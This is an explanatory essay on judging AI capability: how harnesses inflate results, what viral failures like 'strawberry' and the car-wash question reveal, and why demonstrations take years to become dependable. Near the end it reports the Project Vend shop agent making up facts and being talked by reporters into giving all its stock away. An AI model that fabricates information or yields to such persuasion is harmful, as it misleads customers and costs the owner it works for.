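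Boyd's company sells a platform for building agents, so he had a commercial interest in the result. But he streamed the run live and the changelog showed the coaching, which is more than many companies disclose. The run is good evidence that Boyd's whole system, including Opus 5, can finish the game, but weak evidence about Jev's own ability.

### Separating the shares

To test how much Jev contributed, Boyd could fairly easily replace it with a program that chooses at random, leave everything else as it was at the end of the run, and see how far the program gets. If the program also reached the Elite Four, the lists would account for nearly all of the result. If it got stuck in the first cave, Jev's choices must have mattered.

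Researchers more often remove one aid at a time, a method called ablation. If a model makes half as much progress without the map, the map was important for that model. The method works best when only one thing changes. OpenAI's score of 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, was obtained with both new settings, preserved reasoning and summaries, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

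When a new model arrives together with a new harness, researchers can also run the old model in the new harness. Claude's victory in *Pokémon Red* would have been a good opportunity to do this. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suggests that the longer sequences of button presses probably helped Opus 4.7 more than the new zooming tool, because the model could run away from random fights in fewer steps and had more room in its memory for the boulder puzzles. A commenter asked whether earlier Claudes would also do better with these changes, and the reply was that nobody knew for certain.

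Even testing every combination may not show exactly how much each part contributed to the result. Three of the four relevant ARC-AGI-3 scores for Sol and Astra are available, and the fourth is a rough estimate that assumes Sol would gain the same 25 points on ARC Prize's semi-private games as it did on the public ones.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
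| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 33% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The whole improvement, from the top left to the bottom right, is 92 points. Changing the model first and the harness second gives the model 55 points and the harness 37. Changing the harness first gives the harness 25 points and the model 67. Neither order is more correct, because the better model also made better use of the harness. There is often no single percentage of a result that belongs to the model, but here the model accounts for more than half of the improvement in either order.

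### The PokéAgent Challenge

Models are easier to compare when they all face the same conditions. In 2025, Karten and colleagues organised the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition with more than 100 teams, partly because the famous Pokémon runs had used different games, harnesses and rules. The competition had two parts: battles between players, and a race through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald* to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way.

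All entrants in the race played the same version of the game and received the same information: the picture on the screen and a few facts about their creatures' health, but nothing about items, puzzles or moving obstacles. The game kept running while an agent was thinking. Teams could build whatever agent they liked, so the competition compared whole systems. To compare models, the organisers also ran five leading ones in a single harness of their own, which had a pathfinder and helpers for battles, puzzles and checking progress. They describe any such system by what it sees of the game and by its tools, memory, feedback and extra training.

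Of the 22 teams with valid entries in the race, six reached the end. The times below include the organisers' own runs.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best agent that relied purely on a language model | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
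| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

The winning team used a language model to split the task into smaller goals and write a script for each. It then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through practice. These networks played in the race, and they could act far more quickly than a language model. The runner-up also relied on trained networks. The ranking also depends on what the organisers chose to measure. The team Deepest came fifth by time but needed the fewest actions, 649 compared with the winner's 1,608.

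All five models used the organisers' harness, so differences in their results mostly reflect the models themselves, though the harness may suit some models better than others. Speed also counted, which favours a quick model such as Gemini 3 Flash over one that thinks longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, so a single run of each model could easily have been misleading.

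The organisers found that without a harness, leading models achieved "effectively 0%". The models wandered about, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Popular harnesses for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, also did poorly, because the agents lost track of where they were in the story. Karten's team concluded that models needed a good harness to make any progress. That was probably fair for the models they tested, but the team's own later tests in *Emerald* and Fable 5's reported run of *FireRed* suggest it was soon out of date.

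In the battles, 13 of the 16 qualifying places went to teams that had extended the organisers' trained players. Those players had learned from millions of recorded games, many of them between people. Even though all the teams competed under the same rules, a good part of the winners' skill came from work others had already done.

### When the harness counts as part of the system

Many developers object to separating a model's own work from the help it gets. ChatGPT customers get a model with memory, tools and summaries, so they argue that a test with these switched off doesn't measure the product people use. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings that "best match real-world use". Human test-takers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts may handicap it more than taking away notes and tools handicaps a person.

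ARC Prize accepts part of this argument and now reports both kinds of score, clearly labelled. But it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness, relying on the notes the AGI chooses to keep. A shared, minimal harness also stops companies from competing to build the most helpful software for a particular test.

The two views apply to different questions. Someone who wants to know what a product can do for them should test the whole system, with the harness they would use. Someone who wants to know whether one model is better than another, or than last year's, needs to keep the harness fixed. To find out whether a model can handle a task nobody prepared it for, researchers need a task that is new to both the model and the people who wrote the harness.

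It also matters whether the harness would help with other tasks. The features behind Astra's 99.9 per cent are documented, and any developer can use them for accountancy or chemistry as easily as for puzzle games. The Next Web objects that the score came from an assembled system while OpenAI sells a model, but developers can easily add the missing parts. Most of the 474 changes that got Jev through *Pokémon Red* are probably useless outside the game, so a similar result on another task would require a new round of changes.

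## Whether an absurd mistake reveals a lasting limit

Sceptics and optimists also disagree about what failures mean. When a model that can write a compiler miscounts the letters in a word, a sceptic concludes that it never understood anything, while an optimist expects the next version to get it right. Both are guessing at the cause, and researchers can test their guesses.

These mistakes look absurd because people assume that whatever is easy for them is easy in general. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts but had great trouble seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old. This observation, close to Minsky's remark that easy things are hard, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals have been evolving these abilities for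 hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people find it hard. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a friend of Bradshaw's who applied the same idea to the stream in March 2025. The friend thought the average squirrel was better than most language models at keeping hold of a goal, which is an old ability.

The paradox is a reason to expect strange failures, but it can't be used to predict how long they will last. Recognising objects in photographs was hard for computers in 1988, but they now do it well.

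### Three possible causes

A model may fail at an easy task because it never received the information it needed. It may have the information but lack a skill it could learn with more training. Or its design may prevent it from learning the skill, however much training it gets. Each cause would lead to different results when people change the conditions.

| Cause | Somebody rewords the question | Somebody improves the input | A newer model of the same design takes over |
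|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | no change, unless the new wording supplies what was missing | the same model succeeds | still fails while the input stays poor |
| Missing skill | success may come and go with the wording | little change | succeeds more often, even on versions nobody has published |
| Design limit | no change, unless the wording offers a way round the problem | little change | fails about as often as before |

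Contamination can spoil the comparison in the last column, but fresh questions avoid this problem. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that the best-known examples can no longer trip up a model, because "It's been learned."

### The letters in "strawberry"

For a long time, chatbots told people that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that a language model reads text in tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and receives only a number for each. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). Capitals or a bracket in front can change the split, and the variants listed in the paper use 22 different chunks in total. The model is in a similar position to someone who learned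 English entirely by ear, and has to pick up the spelling of each chunk from its training text.

If missing information is the cause, better input should help. Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same text and built the spelling of each chunk into the input of one model in each pair. In the largest pair, the ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry" and the altered one counted three. Over a larger set of words, though, correct counts rose only from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent, and neither model managed to spell a single word backwards. The hidden letters explain part of the failure, but a model that can see them still has to learn what to do with them. (These models had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is tiny by current standards.)

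Researchers disagree about how much the chunks matter. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. The number of chunks in a word was almost uncorrelated with whether a model counted a given letter correctly (about −0.05 on average). Accuracy fell more clearly as words got longer (−0.21) and as the letter occurred more often (−0.31). Chunks seemed to matter more when the models had to give a letter's position in a word, a task on which they did much worse than on counting.

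*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives chunks a larger role. The researchers compared English text with random strings on six tasks, such as counting all the characters in a string, and matched the lengths for five of them. The kind of text made a clear difference in only 25 of their 197 comparisons. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, although familiarity should have favoured the English. The researchers attribute this to software splitting random strings into smaller chunks, 1.9 characters long on average against 3.2 for English, which gives the model a closer look at the individual letters.

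None of this points to a design limit on counting letters in a word. Larni and colleagues found that, in one family of models with the same design, accuracy at counting characters rose from 70 per cent in the smallest model to 96 per cent in the largest. A model can also often work around the chunks by spelling the word out one letter at a time or by running a line of code. But when the same researchers asked for the passage between two numbered character positions in a text of a few hundred words, the best model was right only 6.75 per cent of the time. The models they tested were all fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

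Commercial chatbots took surprisingly long to count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r’s in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported the mistake in a model that OpenAI had released that month, December 2025. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could count the r's "at long last". Users promptly asked about "cranberry", which also has three. One user got the answer "one", and TechRadar got "two" in its own test (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many Rs in strawberry’ test*, 2026).

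9to5Google reported a suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, or written it in by hand. Training on a famous question would look much the same to a user. In either case, a model that can count the r's in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry" probably has the answer to one question without being able to count letters in general.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

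Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times. Only five said "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then recommended walking. (Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to many models through one service and advertises help with this kind of failure.)

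The question contains everything a person needs to answer it, so the explanation some people gave, that it was unclear, is not very convincing. Changing the prompt, however, makes a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 when given only a set of instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, of the kind a commercial product uses, it was right in 0 to 30 per cent of trials. If the model's design prevented it from answering correctly, its accuracy would not vary this much with the prompt.

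Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They used seven open models, for which researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. They moved the car wash from 10 metres away to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred walking, measured as

*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

where *d* is the distance. A positive *s* means that the model says "walk". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, *s* would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape in all seven models:

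*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) − *c*

The constant *c* was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Even the smallest value cuts the odds of "walk" about sevenfold, so the models did take the car into account. But six of them favoured walking short distances so strongly that they switched to "drive" only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh got the original question right for a poor reason. It only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards "drive" was enough to produce the right answer.

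A correct answer to the viral question is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. To test for this, Li's team wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the right answer, because a person can carry a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition applied, but in 18 per cent of trials without the condition, it answered as if the condition applied. Human raters did this about 10 per cent of the time.

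Sixteen of the pairs were of the car-wash type, where something has to be at the destination. When the researchers tested ten models in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of these correctly when the condition applied. GPT-5.4 answered 47 per cent correctly and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent. The sample is small, but the questions were new, so the successful models probably hadn't memorised the answers. The failure looks like the lack of a skill that some companies' models have acquired.

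### The boulder switches in Victory Road

Claude Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road because it could not reliably push the boulders onto the switches. Some viewers thought it could not make out the switch, a small round mark on the floor. Another regular viewer disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 could tell that one tile looked different and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch. More often, it took the tile for an item, which it tended to ignore, or dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its files.

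If this is right, the information reached Opus 4.6 at least some of the time, but the model lacked the habit of looking for the odd tile before pushing boulders and a way to retain what it had found out. Hershey could easily have tested the two explanations by marking the switch clearly in the screenshots and letting Opus 4.6 try again. If it had then solved the puzzles, visual perception would have been the main problem.

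Opus 4.7 could see the switches, which fits the view that Opus 4.6 had lacked a visual skill. But seeing them was not quite enough. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the switch's position in its notes and in a stored screenshot, yet it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Whichever account of Opus 4.6's trouble is right, a successor got through, so the puzzles were not beyond this kind of model.

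The deleted note comes closer to a design limit. People use a language model after its training has stopped, and using it ordinarily doesn't change the model itself. Euny Hong's IBM article describes a video in which Phil Nguyen asked chatbots how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. ChatGPT failed to identify the cup as upside down, even from a photograph. When Nguyen turned it over on camera, ChatGPT said that it "must be one of those reversible cups". A child who has seen the trick once will usually remember it, but a model needs a note or another round of training, and the note can be lost or misread. Even this limit may not be permanent, because engineers may find a way to let models learn during use.

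### Does another mistake of the same kind always follow?

Sceptics can reasonably reply that after one famous mistake is repaired, people soon find another like it, such as "cranberry" after "strawberry". Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average only 46 per cent of the answers were "drive", the correct choice. If people can always find more such mistakes, the repairs may not be fixing the underlying problem.

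The reply is incomplete without evidence about whether mistakes become rarer or harder to find from one model to the next. Enough people searching for long enough will find mistakes in almost anything. Psychologists keep discovering new optical illusions, for example, but these don't mean that human eyesight is broken.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether absurd mistakes persist in newer models. Its benchmark has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water, presented with numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7, released two months later, 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 per cent and GPT-5.5, released a month later, 45.5 per cent. DeepSeek's scores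 fell from 23.8 per cent for the older R1 to 14.4 per cent for V4 Pro.

These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the questions with a model's help and kept versions that made a strong model fail. The results show that newer models still make this kind of mistake, as sceptics say, and that newer Claude models make it somewhat less often. The GPT improvement is small enough that the choice of questions could account for much of it.

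Li's team also ran its test on four of the models. The table gives the team's results for car-wash questions when the condition applied, then for all 100 pairs, averaging accuracy with and without the condition.

| Model | Car-wash type, Li and colleagues | All pairs, Li and colleagues | Impossible requests, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90.8% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
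| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 92.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 80.5% | 41.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores best of the four models on the full set of pairs and worst on the impossible requests, although both tests require noticing an unstated condition. One likely reason is that Li's team offered two options, one of which was right, whereas the other test required the model to object to the request itself. Mistakes "of the same kind" can therefore differ more than the phrase suggests. Someone who wants to show that nothing has changed can usually find a version of the task on which a new model still does badly.

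The models often failed to use relevant knowledge they had. Wu and colleagues collected cases in which four models detected the problem but continued with the task anyway. When asked about the relevant fact on its own, each model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling two models in advance to check whether a task was possible also raised their scores considerably. But the benchmark contains only impossible requests, so this result doesn't show whether the warning also made the models object to feasible ones. Li and colleagues tested three reasoning instructions on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved results, by about 4 percentage points.

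*ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a tool that automatically searches for questions a model gets wrong, reports that newer models eliminated whole categories of error and that the remaining failures were in increasingly specialised scientific topics. This is close to the opposite of what sceptics predict. But such a tool finds failures only where it searches, and the impossible requests show that models still had plenty of everyday failures in mid-2026. Neither test in the table included GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether this is still true of the latest models.

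### A fair comparison with people

Calling a mistake "absurd" also implies a comparison with people, who supposedly would never make it. In "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warned that a system can fail for superficial reasons even when it has the underlying ability. Brooks had given a similar warning about inferring too much from one good performance. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers give people some of the machine's limitations, or give the machine some human ones, before comparing their mistakes.

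In Firestone's own field, vision, for example, image-recognition programs sometimes give confident labels to pictures that look like meaningless patterns. This seems unlike human sight, but the program has to choose a label from its list, while a person can say "that's just a pattern". When he and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between labels too, the people picked the program's label much more often than chance would predict.

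People also do worse on the car-wash question than most would guess. Rapidata put it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, with two buttons and no explanation, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Trained raters working for Li and colleagues chose the right action on that team's questions 96.5 per cent of the time when a hidden condition applied, although the team had used the same ratings to select the questions. Much of the gap between the two groups of people probably comes from how much attention they were paying. Haste is a less likely explanation for the models' mistakes, because the models had to give their reasoning and often wrote several sentences about saving fuel.

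Commenters had a similar argument under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, in which Bradshaw wrote that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. One commenter remembered playing *Red* at eight or nine and failing to get out of the first room, where Claude 3.0 also got stuck. The player has to stand on a carpet and press down, and nothing on the screen makes this obvious. Other children mistook the exit of a forest for a wall. One reached Mt. Moon, lost every creature in a fight, assumed the game was over and deleted the saved file.

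Another commenter added that games seem intuitive only because developers repeatedly test them on people and remove the places where they get stuck. Nobody had done this for language models. Commenters agreed less about which people to compare Claude with. Someone proposed a person who had read everything on the internet about the game, and someone else replied that this person should have no hands or eyes.

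Bradshaw accepted that people get confused by the game too, but he answered that they are much better at getting unstuck. They try new things, stick to a strategy more consistently and learn more from their mistakes, so even a six-year-old who played for as long as Claude would get much further. The first commenter thought that children often escape by asking a parent, which Claude could not do, but later conceded that a comparison with a nine-year-old would have been hard to fault. Neither had a record of a child playing alone for hundreds of hours. (One reader wanted to see a six-year-old do exactly that on a stream.)

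Bradshaw's answer suggests timing how long a model takes to recover from a mistake, which is probably more informative than how silly the mistake looks. Claude improved on that measure, with Opus 4.7 dropping a failing tactic sooner than Opus 4.5 had. But it sometimes gave up too soon and left caves it could have finished.

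## How long a demonstration takes to become dependable use

Optimists and sceptics can agree that a demonstration was genuine and still differ by decades over when people will be able to rely on what it showed. Older cases mostly support the sceptics. Machine translation and driverless cars each took at least 25 years to go from a celebrated demonstration to a service the public could use, and IBM's Watson never reached that stage in cancer care. AI programming has moved much faster since 2024, but it is hard to establish how much faster.

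### Sixty Russian sentences in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and a computer the size of a tennis court printed them in English almost at once. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page story the next day, reported that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many it could store. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, forecast that machines might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years".

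Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the program translated Russian into English. Its dictionary held the stems and endings of Russian words, each with one or two English equivalents and numerical codes. Six rules used the codes to choose between the equivalents and to put the words in order. For instance, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". Under one rule, the computer checked the code of the ending that followed and printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

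That is a real translation decision, and the program did run. But the rules looked only at neighbouring items, and the team had chosen sentences to suit them. There were no questions or negatives, and nearly every verb was in the third person. About forty of the sixty or so sentences concerned chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". The journalists preferred the other twenty, on subjects like law and politics. According to Hutchins, the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those sentences for the demonstration, so they were weaker evidence than the chemistry sentences of what else the system could translate.

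In 1956 Dostert also got the research money he wanted, from the Central Intelligence Agency by way of the National Science Foundation. His enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that the American funders had set up, found that in 1962 the Georgetown group still needed people to correct the computer's output, and that translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The committee saw no machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect". Its samples of recent output included "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs, and two of the systems offered the reader a choice of "onion/bow". In one test, readers of raw machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

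The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than anything the systems produced ten years later. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase for selected sentences, while the later ones had to handle whatever the scientists had written. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later researchers, but it does show how much of the quality in 1954 came from choosing the sentences.

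According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. Part of the delay therefore came from disappointment, which the early promises had helped to cause. More money might not have helped much, though. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, credits the revival of the 1990s to large electronic text collections, which had not existed in Dostert's day. In the late 1970s, a Canadian system was already translating weather forecasts, a very narrow kind of text. In 2006, 52 years after the demonstration, Google opened a free service for general text that was good enough to give the gist of a foreign web page. Google's method owed almost nothing to the six rules, so anyone who had extrapolated from the 1954 program would have committed the first-step fallacy.

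### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The day after the final programme, IBM and Nuance (2011) announced they would adapt Watson for health care and expected to have products on sale in 18 to 24 months. IBM roughly kept to this timetable, although with different partners. In early 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* announced the first commercial products based on Watson, including one for cancer care.

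So this forecast was right about when a product would be on sale but wrong about how useful it would be. In 2017, Scientific American published *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT. Three years after IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, only a few dozen hospitals used it. In nearly six years, its developers had trained it on seven types of cancer. Its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, who entered the treatments they would choose for each kind of patient, and it was not trained on whether patients survived.

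A nurse at a Florida hospital spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into IBM's Watson. STAT's reporters watched it recommend a chemotherapy that the hospital's doctors had already chosen. Doctors in India and Southeast Asia told the reporters that Watson saved time. Studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local specialists, which ranged from about 33 per cent in a Danish hospital to 96 per cent for some cancers elsewhere. Even the highest figure shows only that Watson could match the specialists' recommendations. No independent study had examined whether Watson helped patients. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, replied that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But the benefit of a parachute is clear without a trial because almost everyone who jumps without one dies, whereas these patients already had oncologists, so any benefit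 Watson added would be harder to see.

*Jeopardy!* was a poor guide to this work. Its clues are short and clearly written, and each has one accepted answer, while medical records are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that teaching a machine to read these records was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The hospital gave up on the project after spending more than three years and $60 million on it. When the doctors in New York met to train Watson on bladder cancer, they also found that for some patients there was too little evidence to call any treatment the right one.

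The hospital product also wasn't quite the machine that had won the quiz. It kept the Watson name but not all of its ability. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, Watson's research director described Watson as a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies", which IBM combined differently for each use.

IBM kept demonstrating Watson. In 2014, visitors to the company's new offices in Manhattan sat in a darkened dome and watched Watson turn a strange set of symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses. Language Log's *Ouch* (2019), which quotes a description of the show, also reports that a Watson salesperson had tried to sell the blog's author a system for analysing interviews with autistic people. He had already tested IBM's speech software on such recordings and found that it couldn't tell the speakers apart. He suspected that IBM's researchers understood the limits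 but its managers did not. In January 2022, eleven years after the quiz, the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it was buying the data and analytics part of IBM's Watson Health business.

### From Pittsburgh to San Diego

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Navlab 5*, on the tour, called "No Hands Across America", a program used video of the road to decide which way to turn, while the two men worked the throttle and brake.

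In a Carnegie Mellon article (2015), Pomerleau recalled that twenty years earlier his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Those 20 years had just passed, and he now thought commercial vehicles were "still probably five or 10 years" away. His second forecast was a good one, as Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By then, according to InsideEVs, the work had moved from university laboratories to military-backed races and then to technology companies.

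Waymo's ridership grew slowly at first and then very fast. The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, which relays the company's own figures. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was open in 14 cities by September 2026. State data for that month show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those empty miles are a problem for the company's profits, but they aren't evidence that the cars drive badly.

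Some problems remain. American safety agencies have been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and police officers or firefighters in San Francisco have occasionally had to deal with stuck cars. The service is also still small, since Uber handles half a million passenger trips in less than half an hour. Still, members of the public in San Francisco can order a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and thousands do so every day. It took 25 years to get from the minivan to the first such service and 31 to reach 14 cities. Like the Canadian weather translator, Waymo's cars first became dependable in a limited area that the company had chosen.

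People remember the translator and Watson largely because the promises were so large and the results so disappointing, so these three cases are not a random sample of demonstrations. Demonstrations that quickly become ordinary products make dull stories, and those that lead nowhere are usually forgotten. Some delays are short. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in November 2020, and by the following summer biologists could download the program and hundreds of thousands of its predictions. The famous cases show that a delay of decades is possible, but nobody can calculate a typical delay from them.

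### Why one success is so far from reliability

Much of the delay has a simple mathematical explanation. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole, then the chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds at a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. To succeed 90 per cent of the time, it has to get 99.9 per cent of the steps right, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

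| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The 1995 minivan steered itself for 98 per cent of the distance. If each mile had an independent 2 per cent chance of needing a human to steer, somebody would have had to take the wheel on about one ten-mile trip in six. That was excellent for a research project, but a taxi with no driver would have to be far more reliable.

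The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with 99 per cent success per step catches nine out of ten of its errors in time, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and it finishes the 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. This is why getting unstuck sooner helped Claude so much in *Pokémon*. Mistakes also tend to cluster, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. An agent may do one kind of task almost perfectly and fail another nearly every time, and a customer who needs the second kind may not be able to tell this from an average success rate.

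Proving that a system is reliable also takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. For less than once in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for every death on the road. By the same arithmetic, a company would need around 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile, which is far more than any single drive could cover.

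### The length of task a model can finish

METR's "time horizon" quantifies the gap between what a model can do sometimes and what it can do usually. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length measures difficulty, and the model may need far more or far less time than the person.

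On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks become about eleven times as long, so each doubling in length cuts the odds by roughly a third. Extending the curve would put 95 per cent success at tasks of about two minutes, but that figure is only an illustration, because a curve fitted to a few hundred tasks is not very trustworthy at its ends.

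METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. In January 2026 it listed a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Opus 4.6, from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

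The 80 per cent horizon is also growing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that it was doubling about every 4.2 months. Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80 per cent horizon. If the trend continued and the curve kept its shape, a model's successors would take roughly 14 months to reach 80 per cent success on tasks that the model finished half the time, and about two and a half years to reach 95 per cent.

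Those are short delays by the standards of 1954 or 1995, but they apply to tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real programming problems, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software. A system that succeeds four times out of five is also well short of dependable.

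### A shop run by Claude

Project Vend is a rare case of a demonstration that its organisers have repeated under harder conditions. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave generous discounts. Anthropic reports that one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

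For the second phase, the companies used newer models and opened in more places. Anthropic reported that the project now made a profit every week. But *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who had been invited to test an agent of their own, talked it into giving everything away.

The profits reflected a large improvement in average performance, probably because of both better models and better tools. But a shop also has to cope with its worst customers, and the giveaway showed that a single persuasive one could still undo weeks of profit, so an owner could not have left the agent unsupervised.

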